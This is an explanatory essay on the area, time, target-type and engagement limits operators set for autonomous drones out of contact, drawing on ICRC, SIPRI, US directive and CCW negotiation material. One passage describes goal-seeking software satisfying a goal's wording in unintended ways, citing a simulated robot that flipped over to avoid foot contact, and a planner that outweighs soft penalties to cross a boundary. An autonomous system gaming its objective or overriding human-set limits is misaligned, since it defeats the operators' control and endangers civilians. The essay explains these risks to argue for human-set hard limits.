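# Limits of area, time and target type for drones operating out of contact

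## What the limits are and when they matter

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Some of these weapons are drones. A drone can lose its radio link when the enemy jams it, a ridge blocks it, or the aircraft flies too far away. The drone is then out of contact, so nobody can send it orders and it cannot report what it has found. An autonomous drone can keep searching and attacking while out of contact. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, listed operation in "communications denied" environments among the military motives for more autonomy.

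The operators therefore have to decide before the link is lost what the drone may and may not do in the next hour, without knowing what it will meet.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the means of control into settings on the weapon, control over its surroundings (exclusion zones, barriers, warning signs) and supervision by a person who can step in. A drone out of contact cannot be supervised, and its surroundings are hard to control because an army can seldom keep civilians out of territory that the enemy holds. Control therefore depends almost entirely on the settings.

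Take an invented mission. A fixed-wing drone flying at 40 m/s searches an area 20 km long and 10 km wide for mobile air-defence radars, and it spends 45 minutes out of contact. Its operators can limit it in these ways:

- They can limit the area with a geofence, a boundary stored on board. A keep-in fence holds the aircraft inside an area, here the 200 km² rectangle, and a keep-out fence holds it outside one, such as a town. They can also mark a restricted engagement area, where the drone may fly but may not use force, or may do so only with fresh human permission. (A drone out of contact cannot get that permission, so for this mission the two versions come to the same thing.)
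- They can limit the time with a mission timeout, after which the drone must stop engaging whether or not it has finished its task. Here that is 45 minutes.
- They can limit the targets to a permitted target class, the kinds of object the drone may engage, with everything else forbidden. Here the class is mobile air-defence radars.
- They can cap the number of engagements. A loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives into its target, has a cap of one by construction. If the drone carries several missiles, somebody has to choose the number.

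A drone can check area and time limits by measuring its own position and reading its own clock, though jamming can corrupt the position. A limit on target type is harder to apply because it concerns an object some distance away that the drone can detect only through its sensors. The software uses a target profile, which is a sensor pattern, such as a shape or a radar signal, that it treats as a sign of a permitted target. Bode and Watts point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) that a profile can only approximate the target the user has in mind.

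### Hard limits, orders and goals

All of these are hard limits here, meaning that people set them and the drone's software may not relax them, even if its mission logic recommends doing so. Operators could instead give the drone an order to interpret or a goal to pursue. The three approaches might produce the same behaviour on an uneventful flight, but they differ when something unexpected happens. Suppose that half an hour into the mission, the drone detects a matching radar 1 km beyond the eastern edge of the rectangle.

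If a drone is ordered to "search the rectangle and attack the air-defence radars there", which radars it attacks depends on how its software turns those words into rules. "There" could include or exclude a radar just outside the rectangle that protects the ground inside, or one whose estimated position is uncertain by a kilometre. A programmer may have settled these cases or never thought of them, and the operators might learn which only after the strike.

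Now suppose the software is given the goal of reducing the threat to friendly aircraft crossing the rectangle. If the radar is outside the rectangle but guides missiles that can reach into it, destroying the radar serves the goal, and the software may well plan a route out to it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical paper that draws on a meeting with roboticists and computer scientists, contrasts a directive algorithm, which fixes both the destination and the route, with a system that gets only a general goal and works out how to reach it. Goals are attractive because the second kind of system can adapt to its surroundings, but it can also satisfy the wording of the goal in ways nobody wanted. In one case the paper describes, researchers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the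 ground, and it learned to flip over and move on its elbows, with no foot contact.

With a hard limit, the drone compares the radar's estimated position with the stored boundary and withholds the attack, however strongly the mission logic favours a strike. The radar survives and may later be used to shoot something down.

A hard limit has to act as a veto, outside the calculation a planner uses to weigh penalties and rewards. A penalty inside that calculation can easily be mistaken for a hard limit. If a planner loses 10 points for crossing the fence and gains 50 for destroying a radar, it will cross to destroy the radar. A larger penalty makes crossing rarer, but some combination of rewards can still outweigh it. With a veto in place, the same drone could still choose its own search pattern, altitude and order of approach within the rectangle.

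### Two senses of predictability

The usual argument for limits is that they make a weapon predictable. The 2019 ICRC paper distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which the system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it means knowing what outcome will follow from activating the system in particular circumstances. The paper distinguishes both from reliability, which concerns how often the system fails.

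An anti-personnel landmine can be highly reliable, and it is about as predictable in the narrow sense as a weapon can be, because it explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it or when. The paper applies the same reasoning to anti-radar loitering weapons. Such a weapon may attack every time it detects one specific type of radar signal, and only then, but its user still does not know which radar it will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

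Operators can understand a drone's mechanism completely and still not know what it will attack, because that also depends on its surroundings. Limits restrict the possible outcomes. Each engagement has a place x, a time t and an object c. The limits require that x lies inside the permitted area A, that t is no later than the timeout T, that c belongs to the permitted class C, and that there are at most N engagements in all. If the limits hold, the operators know that any engagement will meet these conditions, but not which engagements will happen.

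A limit bounds the possible outcomes without specifying which will occur. Before launch, the operators of the radar-hunting drone can say that any strike will fall inside a given rectangle, within 45 minutes, on an air-defence radar, but not which radar it will hit or exactly when. Whether knowing the bounds is enough depends on what is inside them. If the rectangle is empty desert, the bounds may be nearly all a commander needs to know. If it contains villages, many questions remain, including what the law requires the commander to have foreseen.

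A mine also shows that a tight limit on area does little by itself. A mine cannot move, so it covers only a few square metres, far less than any geofence allows a drone. But a traditional mine has no time limit, and its target type is anything heavy enough to set it off. According to the ICRC paper, anti-personnel mines had indiscriminate effects in most places where armies used them. A treaty banned them in 1997.

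Besides shrinking the set, shorter times and smaller areas leave less opportunity for the surroundings to change after the operators last looked at them. They cannot supply predictability in the narrow sense. If a machine-learning system recognises the targets and nobody can explain its outputs, limiting the area restricts where its mistakes can occur but does not make it any less opaque.

### How armed forces use autonomous weapons now

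Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several weapons that have been in service for decades and can select and engage targets under defined conditions: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on American warships, the Patriot air-defence missile, and Harpy-type loitering munitions. A 2017 SIPRI survey, cited in the 2019 ICRC paper, counted 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

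The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) describes how armed forces use such weapons. They generally direct them only at military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, rather than civilian objects put to military use. They mostly use the weapons where there are no civilians, or take steps to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The paper makes an exception for mines, which armies have used with far fewer restrictions.

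(Boulanin and colleagues went further in 2020 and wrote that direct human supervision covers all existing autonomous weapons. That sits badly with their own remark that nobody can supervise a landmine, and the ICRC's "almost all" looks like the safer description.)

The way a gun bolted to a ship is used largely limits its area and time of operation. The gun can only hit targets within range of the ship, and the crew can switch the automatic mode on when missiles approach and off again afterwards. If the gun tracks the wrong object, someone may notice, though this safeguard can fail. Boulanin and colleagues describe two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which Patriot batteries were involved in attacks on friendly forces, and trace them to the difficulty of getting a supervisor to react after long stretches of boredom. A supervisor who sometimes fails is still better than none, but supervision requires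 a communication link.

### A weapon that roams

A mobile drone out of contact lacks most of these safeguards. One example is the Harpy, an old and well-known anti-radar loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes and openly markets for this kind of work. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and as "fire and forget". IAI also says on its website that users can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

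Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, list the Harpy's range as 200 km and its endurance as nine hours. It flies to a designated loitering area, searches for radio frequencies its users specified beforehand, and can home in on a match and destroy the emitter without immediate supervision. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if it does not find its target. Watts and Bode worked from public material, much of it from manufacturers, and they caution that a weapon may have such features without any armed force using them. Some development work on the Harpy also added a datalink, so it does not always have to operate out of contact.

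The Harpy already has rough counterparts to the limits above. Its frequency list serves as a permitted target class, its single warhead limits it to one engagement, and its fuel sets a time limit if nothing else does. But that limit is nine hours, twelve times the 45 minutes of the invented mission, and a lot can change on the ground in that time. The catalogue describes the loitering area as a place to search, which is a weaker limit than a boundary on where the weapon may strike.

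Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts the Harpy with homing missiles that a person directs and that have only a short flight in which to find a target. The Harpy flies for longer and without that human direction. The ICRC made a similar but more general distinction in 2016. It thought a legal assessment might find a stationary weapon acceptably predictable if it has one task, few target types, simple surroundings and a short period of operation. The conclusion could be "very different" for a weapon with several tasks and target types that moves over a wide area or operates for a long time in cluttered surroundings.

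The radar-hunting drone falls between these cases. It has one task and one target class, but it moves and nobody supervises it. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that settings on the weapon can be enough by themselves in most combat, and they see a need for supervision in all but the most static and predictable environments. The ICRC is slightly less strict in its 2025 paper, calling for supervision wherever feasible and, where it isn't, an effective mechanism for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. On either view, a drone out of contact needs tighter limits than a supervised one.

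### How much the limits remove

How much difference do the limits make to the invented mission? Start with the fence. In 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, a drone flying at 40 m/s covers 108 km. If nothing confines it, it could end up anywhere within 108 km of the point where it lost contact. That is a circle of π × 108², or about 36,600 km², which is larger than Belgium. The permitted rectangle is 200 km². Without the fence, the area the drone could reach is about 183 times the area its operators meant it to search. (Steady wind hardly matters here. A 10 m/s wind would shift the whole circle 27 km downwind without changing its size.)

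The factor of 183 measures where the drone could go. A drone that works properly would spend its 45 minutes inside the rectangle with or without a fence, so the factor is a poor estimate of how much the fence changes an average flight. It is the right figure for someone who is responsible for every possible strike and cannot rule out a navigation fault, a badly worded goal or the drone pursuing a radar outside the rectangle. Without an enforced boundary, that person would need to know about civilians, friendly troops and similar-looking radars across all 36,600 km².

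The timeout matters too, because the reachable area grows with the square of the flight time. If the drone had fuel for nine hours, like the Harpy, and neither a fence nor a timeout, it could fly twelve times as far and reach roughly 144 times the area. But a timeout alone could not replace the fence. To shrink the circle to 200 km², the operators would have to cut its radius to 8 km, which the drone flies in about 3 minutes and 20 seconds. It needs more than 8 minutes to fly the length of the rectangle once.

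## What commanders and lawyers must be able to foresee

Knowing the limits on a drone's strikes is not enough to judge whether a strike within them would be lawful. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the use of force in armed conflict, an attacker may aim only at military objectives (the rule of distinction). The attacker must also take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). Whether a strike meets these rules depends on what is near the target at the time, which the operators of a drone out of contact cannot see.

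The ICRC's October 2025 position paper builds an argument for limits on this difficulty. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to make the legal judgments, because the law binds people and the states and armed groups they act for.
2. Once a person has activated the weapon, nobody intervenes before it strikes. The user probably does not know what it will strike, or exactly where and when.
3. The user therefore has to judge, at activation, whether every strike that could happen would be lawful, across the whole area and the whole period in which the weapon is active.
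4. Nobody can do this unless strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes down.

Under step 3, the user must be satisfied that a strike would be lawful at every place x in the permitted area A, at every time t up to the timeout T, and against every object c that could trigger the weapon. The set of such objects is larger than the permitted class C because it includes anything the sensors might mistake for a radar.

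If a radar could be parked against the wall of a crowded apartment block in one corner of the rectangle, where a strike would kill far too many people to be proportionate, the user cannot say that every possible strike would be lawful, even if the rest of the 200 km² is empty. The user could exclude that corner or find good evidence that no radar will be there in the next 45 minutes.

### Whether a person has to judge each use

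The ICRC supports the first step by pointing out that states and armed groups are abstractions that can act only through people, and that some rules address people directly. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but a person still has to decide whether the result is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

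States largely agree that the law binds people and not machines, but they disagree about how closely a person must consider each use of a weapon. At talks in Geneva on 1 September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected to draft wording under which people would determine that the use of a weapon would comply with the law. Israel argued that IHL requires a lawful outcome but does not prescribe the decisions that lead to it, and that people can exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

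An air force might approve a standard radar-hunting mission, with set limits on area, time and targets, and fly it every day for a month. On the ICRC's view, somebody must reassess the circumstances before each launch, since a village that was empty last week may now be full of refugees. Israel's position seems to leave more room for relying on the standing approval, provided that the strikes turn out to be lawful. But anyone could hardly expect lawful strikes in an inhabited area without checking who is there that day. The two positions probably differ more for missions over open sea, where little changes from one launch to the next.

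### When an attack begins

The third step depends on what counts as an attack. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether each strike by a drone carrying several missiles is an attack or the whole flight is a single one. They also disagree about whether an attack begins when a person activates the drone or only when the drone picks out a particular radar. In the ICRC's view, the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a target, and each attack begins at activation.

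Counting each strike as a separate attack affects proportionality. Say the drone destroys four radars, and one of the strikes also kills a family living next door. If the whole flight were one attack, the commander could weigh those deaths against the value of all four radars, but if each strike is an attack, the value of the one radar beside the house has to justify them.

The ICRC gives two reasons for applying the legal duties that govern attacks from activation onward. The first is that people must make the legal assessments, and activation is the last point at which they can. The second is a precedent in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates particular kinds of weapon. Once somebody lays a mine, the protocol applies several duties that usually govern attacks.

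The first reason is weaker than it looks. It assumes that a person must be able to judge the attack, and infers that the attack must begin while a person still can. Somebody could accept the assumption and conclude instead that armies should not use a weapon when nobody can judge the situation at the moment it strikes. The precedent is better evidence, because it shows that states have already tied the duties of an attacker to a human act that may come long before the explosion. (A mine does at least stay where somebody put it.)

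Norway raised a more practical objection in Geneva. It accepted that a judgment made before activation can be enough, but not always, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Norway did not think this meant constant direct control. But whenever the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Ecuador also thought that a human evaluation made beforehand could not be enough by itself.

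Suppose that 20 minutes after the drone loses contact, its operators learn from another aircraft that a refugee convoy has stopped inside the rectangle. They ought to reassess and perhaps call off the mission, but they cannot contact the drone. Norway's position seems to allow the launch only if the operators could reasonably expect beforehand that they would not need to change their minds during the 45 minutes.

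Ireland made a similar proposal, and Finland replied that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. It added that an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it after that point. This is fair, but the periods are very different. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two, whereas the drone could strike 45 minutes after anyone was last able to stop it.

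For a drone out of contact, the exact moment an attack begins may matter less than this dispute suggests, because the last human judgment comes before the link is lost whichever moment lawyers choose. Norway's objection bears on whether a judgment that old can still satisfy the law, and therefore on how long the drone may operate without a new one.

### How much foresight is enough

Read literally, a duty to assess "all possible strikes" would rule out nearly every weapon, since nobody can exclude every malfunction. Elsewhere, the ICRC's paper is more modest, saying that users must account for "reasonably foreseeable and relevant" changes in circumstances and be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. At the Geneva talks, Singapore similarly argued that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada wanted the word "reasonably"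 in the text, and Ukraine referred to the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed.

The operators need to know enough about the rectangle to say that no strike they can reasonably foresee would be unlawful, but they don't need to know which radar the drone will hit.

It is less clear how unlikely a bad strike has to be before commanders and lawyers can disregard it, and the paper offers no threshold. Suppose analysts estimate a 2% chance that the drone will attack a civilian airport radar. If they know that such a radar stands in the rectangle and resembles the target, the ICRC would probably regard the launch as indiscriminate. It gives the example of a weapon set to attack troop carriers in an area where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The answer is less obvious if the 2% is only a general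 allowance for error and nobody has reason to expect a civilian radar nearby.

The proportionality rule is somewhat less strict, because it compares the harm an attacker expects with the advantage the attacker anticipates. A small chance of serious harm therefore counts for less than the certainty of the same harm. But the rule applies only to incidental harm and does not excuse aiming a weapon at a civilian object.

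I think the fourth step of the argument, that foresight requires constraints, is the easiest to accept if "constraints" includes favourable surroundings as well as settings on the weapon.

Users need limits on area and time, but the argument for them does not establish how large the area or how long the period may be. A weapon hunting warships in an empty stretch of ocean may need only a loose boundary. A commander with fresh reports on an empty desert could justify a larger area and a longer period than one whose reports on a populated valley are a day old.

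Finland's remark about software also raises the possibility that the drone could make some of the judgments itself. It might recognise a convoy beside the radar and cancel the strike. The ICRC doubts that a formula can capture the context that legal judgments need. But software that can only cancel strikes does not add to the strikes the user has to consider. It can make a bad outcome less likely, and the user can rely on it as far as tests show that it works.

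On this view, limits cannot make every weapon acceptable. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing", and it would like a treaty to prohibit such weapons. It has particular doubts about machine-learning systems that keep changing after an attack has begun, which it thinks would probably be unlawful even under tight limits.

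### The commander's own reasons

Commanders would have reasons to limit the drone even if the law did not require it. One is to keep their own forces out of its way. Armies routinely assign ground and airspace to a unit for a set period so that other units can plan around it. If the drone may engage only inside the 200 km² rectangle and only for 45 minutes, friendly radar crews need to stay out of that area until the timeout passes.

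The target profile gives friendly radar crews very little protection if both armies own the same model of radar, or if one is using a set captured from the other. The crews' safety then depends mainly on the geographic fence.

Commanders also have to answer for the results, and investigators can compare a strike with the limits set for the drone. If the drone hits a radar 3 km outside the fence, they would look at the navigation system, the software that enforces the boundary, and the people who tested both. If it hits a genuine radar inside the fence and kills people in the house next door, they would look at what the commander knew about the area and why the launch went ahead.

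Commanders and states may still escape responsibility. Sri Lanka's delegate in Geneva noted that criminal liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, which makes it hard to hold a commander liable for an algorithm's failure. Pakistan's delegate worried about wording that would let a state meet its obligation simply by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply. A commander can take every care before launch and still have no way to constrain what the weapon does afterwards. Limits that the drone enforces on board provide some constraint, but only for events the commander foresaw.

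### The American directive

US policy has included some of these limits since 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required confidence that autonomous weapons would complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with what commanders and operators intended, but it had no similar requirement for geographic area. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with those intentions and with other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

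For a drone out of contact, the only remaining option is to end the engagement. The clause governs where and when the weapon engages, so it is closer to a restricted engagement area than to a keep-in fence. A drone that strayed over the boundary without attacking anything would not obviously breach it. The clause also sets no maximum area or duration. If a commander intends a nine-hour search of an entire province, the weapon satisfies the clause by staying within those bounds.

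The clause also doesn't specify a permitted target class. The phrase about operational constraints is broad enough to include one, and the directive deals with target types elsewhere. If developers change an approved weapon's intended targets so much that the original approval no longer covers it, senior officials have to review it again. Some weapons can skip the senior review, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks, but only if an operator supervises them and they engage equipment rather than people. The radar-hunting drone has no supervisor for 45 minutes, so it would ordinarily need senior approval before formal development and again before entering service.

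Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) listed additional design constraints among the new policy's improvements, but found no radical change from the previous policy. It objected that officials could still waive some senior reviews and that key terms remained ambiguous.

The directive may soon change again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days and to review the policy every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to ask the secretary how the department would reduce the risks of a hurried revision if the update shortened testing, sped up fielding or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions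 Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended tightening the definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 clause is the latest one available.

### The United Nations draft

The directive binds only the American military. For several years, states have discussed common rules in a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the CCW and decides by consensus. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an "instrument", which could be a binding treaty or something weaker.

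The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, came close to a full list of the limits on the invented drone. Paragraph 7 of its third part recommended five measures:

- A. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
- B. Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
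- C. Make sure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- D. Make sure that people can deactivate it in good time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
- E. Keep its operation within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to military objects.

Measure B covers all four settings on the radar-hunting drone. Measure C would make them hard limits by preventing the drone from changing them, though the word "significantly" leaves some doubt about small changes. For example, the drone might find a radar 1 km beyond the eastern edge and move the edge by 1 km to include it. That change seems significant despite the short distance, because the drone would then be striking in a place that nobody had assessed. Only the automatic half of measure D is useful for a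 drone out of contact.

The draft worded these measures less strongly than the rule they support. Paragraph 2 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances, but paragraph 7, which covers the measures, opens with "States should ensure". A state could therefore accept a firm duty to foresee the effects while treating the limits that make foresight possible as advice. The whole text was also provisional, because the group had agreed that no part would be final until every part was agreed.

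### Requirements or examples

Delegations were still discussing the draft in March 2026 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The chair had rearranged it by the final session, which began on 31 August. The measures were now in paragraph 38, and the chair's latest suggestion dropped the limit on the number of engagements. The separate clause about a perimeter also seems to have been removed, but the limit on geographical scope remained.

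The most important disagreement on 1 September was over whether the measures were requirements. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC argued that all of them are necessary as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary. It pointed out that the draft contained no numerical threshold, so no state would be accepting a maximum area or number of hours. Bangladesh thought the draft was already too permissive. It feared that words such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, and asked for clear obligations.

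Canada wanted states to choose among the measures according to the context, and did not regard them as existing obligations or as a list that states must satisfy in full. Australia took a similar view and could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Israel asked for language presenting them as practical tools that states can use where appropriate.

The ICRC's point about thresholds answers part of this. Commanders lose little flexibility by having to set an area if they can choose any area they want. Canada and Australia have a stronger case for weapons other than roaming drones. A gun defending a ship, for example, already has a short range and a crew supervising it, so a further limit on where it can operate might add nothing. But it is difficult to see how users of an unsupervised, moving drone could foresee its effects without a boundary and a time limit.

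The United States took a position between these. It considered three things always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. How thorough these had to be would depend on what was feasible. The chair's draft referred to people being able to limit a weapon's effects, but the American delegate wanted stronger language, arguing that they must actually limit them as far as the law requires. The delegate also wanted the text to mention changing the time or place of an attack, since moving a mission to a time when the area is empty may protect civilians better than shortening it.

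The Americans were more doubtful about deactivating weapons or intervening during a mission, which they said is not always feasible. They proposed that states take such measures where they can, and that weapons become inactive when they no longer serve their military purpose. The second condition is looser than a fixed timeout, because a radar-hunting drone arguably serves its purpose for as long as there is a radar left to find.

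Singapore objected to Ireland's proposal that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It took this to imply constant human control, which it considered contrary to the idea of autonomy and impossible in practice. An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too few for a person to intervene usefully. If anything, this objection makes limits set beforehand more important, because the less people can do during a mission, the more they must rely on those limits.

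States also disagreed about individual limits. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted the number of engagements back in the text, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes was a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. Those who left it out could reply that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covers it, as Norway accepted. But someone programming a drone with six missiles could more easily overlook that general phrase than an explicit reference to the number of engagements.

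China found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too limiting and proposed keeping only the types of targets. It argued that different battlefields call for different measures and that no list can be exhaustive. Its proposal would remove the limits on duration and geographical scope, which are the easiest for a drone to apply, and keep the limit on target type, which is the hardest.

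In a working paper for the session, the ICRC called on states to keep the existing elements and tighten the limit on targets by restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as military radars (ICRC 2026). It also sought a prohibition on weapons that target people.

The chair's version of Measure C allowed substantial changes to mission parameters only if a person made or authorised them, and several states objected. Israel preferred to forbid changes that would violate IHL, so that a system could update itself within legal and technical limits set in advance. The United States saw practical and legal problems with the paragraph, and China feared that it might require constant human control. Belgium, by contrast, worried that someone at the manufacturer might approve a change, and asked that the person be someone operating the system.

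Israel's alternative would be hard to apply to a drone out of contact. If the rule is only that a change must not lead to a violation, the drone or its programmer has to work out in advance which changes would be lawful. The limits were meant to leave that sort of contextual judgment with people. A narrower version would cause less trouble. Operators could assess and approve two search areas before launch, then let the drone switch from one to the other.

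### The September report and the Review Conference

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed and that the text was not yet public.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the report's contents the following week at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report keeps a requirement of control and human judgment, explains how people exercise them, and includes measures for doing so. It also keeps the core of the argument for foresight, because it requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

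His summary does not list the measures, so it is unclear whether the limits on targets, duration and area remained intact, or whether the number of engagements was added back. There is some reason for caution, because Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Switzerland had already said on 1 September that the list of practical measures had shrunk considerably, perhaps too much.

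The report recommended that the Review Conference of November 2026 endorse the elements, without prejudging the nature of any instrument or the result of future discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. Following these recommendations would not make the limits binding.

States entered the conference with different aims. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Britain and China supported further work under the CCW without committing themselves to a treaty. Russia also wanted the group to continue, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own methods of control. Because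 the CCW required consensus, the states that wanted binding limits needed Russia's agreement to begin negotiating them there.

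## Drawing the area where the drone may fly and engage

No agreed text sets a maximum area, so planners have to work out the boundary from the mission. A place can be safe to fly over and still be a bad place for a strike. If planners draw one line around the ground they want to search, such as the 20 km by 10 km rectangle for the radar-hunting drone, and let the drone attack anywhere inside it, they may allow strikes in such places.

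If one boundary governs both flight and force, the planner can protect a hospital inside the area only by keeping the drone away from it, which makes the surrounding ground harder to search. The drone also needs room to turn at the end of each search leg, and the planner would have to permit strikes in that space even if nobody had checked who lives there.

The flight boundary constrains the aircraft's position, but the engagement boundary has to constrain the target's position, because a drone could be well inside the rectangle when it fires a missile at a radar 5 km outside it.

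### Working inward

Add some details to the invented mission. The rectangle contains a town 2 km square and a hospital compound 600 m long and 100 m wide. A friendly battalion holds the ground just south of the rectangle, and its patrols sometimes cross the southern edge. The planner could proceed as follows:

1. Draw the outer keep-in boundary, here the 200 km² rectangle, and ask whoever controls the airspace to reserve it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), an American manual on coordinating attacks, calls such a reservation a restricted operations zone. Other aircraft need authorisation from the organisation that owns the zone before they enter.
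2. Draw keep-out zones where the drone may not fly at all. The town is one, because a drone that failed above it could fall on people.
3. Draw the engagement area inside what remains. The planner removes a 2 km strip along the southern edge to protect the patrols, and removes the hospital, which the drone may overfly but not attack.

Each zone then needs a margin, because weapons and wreckage can cause harm some distance from the intended point of impact. If the drone breaks up at a height of 500 m while flying at 40 m/s, the pieces take about 10 seconds to fall and travel up to 400 m forward, ignoring wind and air resistance. The keep-out zone should therefore extend at least 400 m beyond the town. This figure assumes that a failing drone comes down steeply, but an intact airframe could glide much farther.

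The margin for weapon effects depends on the warhead and on where a missile might land if it misses. American planners use reference tables that give a collateral effects radius for each weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later version, requires them to check the hazard area around a target for protected people and objects and to try to reduce the danger, for instance by changing the weapon or the fuse. A drone out of contact has only the weapons and settings it took off with, so the planner has to choose a margin that works for all of them.

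Suppose that margin is 500 m. Taking 500 m off the northern, eastern and western edges and 2 km off the south leaves 19 km by 7.5 km, or 142.5 km². The town with its margin removes another 8.8 km² and the hospital 1.5 km². The drone may then fly over about 192 km² but attack targets in only about 132 km², two-thirds of the original rectangle. (It also needs margins for turning and for errors in its own position, which depend on how its software enforces the fence.)

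Circles and other simple shapes fit complicated sites badly, as Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021) point out in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. A fence that is too large keeps a drone out of places it could legitimately enter, and one that is too small lets it stray into the site. The smallest circle around the hospital compound covers nearly five times the compound's area. But once the planner adds a 500 m margin around both the circle and the compound's outline, the circular zone is only about 30% larger than the close-fitting one. A careful outline therefore makes less difference when the weapon is dangerous over a wide area and needs a large margin.

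### What a crew can do that the drone cannot

Armed forces already divide up the ground in similar ways. The American manual and instruction describe several measures that a planner could translate into zones for the drone:

| Measure | What it permits | Who can set or change it | What a drone out of contact cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fire area | No strikes inside, and no effects from strikes outside | A unit of any size can set one, and its headquarters can approve exceptions for individual missions | Ask for an exception or learn of a new area |
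| Restrictive fire area | Strikes that stay within stated restrictions | Normally a battalion or larger unit | Ask the headquarters to agree to a strike that exceeds the restrictions |
| Kill box | Attacks on surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up | The commanders of the land, sea or air forces in an operation | Learn that the box has moved or closed early |
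| No-strike list | No attacks on listed sites while they keep their protection | The commander for the region approves the list, and that command can remove a site after assessing its military use | Receive additions or query an entry that looks wrong |

A restrictive fire area is much simpler for a drone out of contact than for a crew. If the area limits warhead size, the planner knows before launch whether the drone's warhead complies. The area is then either open or closed for the whole mission, because nobody can negotiate an exception in flight.

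A second exception to a no-fire area applies when an enemy inside it attacks a friendly force. The commander of that force may respond with the minimum force needed to defend it. A planner should leave this exception out of the drone's software, because a drone out of contact cannot receive the engaged commander's judgment on whether the danger is immediate or how much force is enough.

The kill box looks like the closest match for an autonomous drone, because it lets aircraft attack without checking back. It is also three-dimensional and keeps uninvolved aircraft and ground forces out. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in the manual that a kill box is not permission to fire indiscriminately. A crew inside one still has to identify each target and consider what is around it. If planners give the same box to a drone, they have to do much of that work for the entire box before launch, so a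 box that is a reasonable size for a crew may be far too large for a drone.

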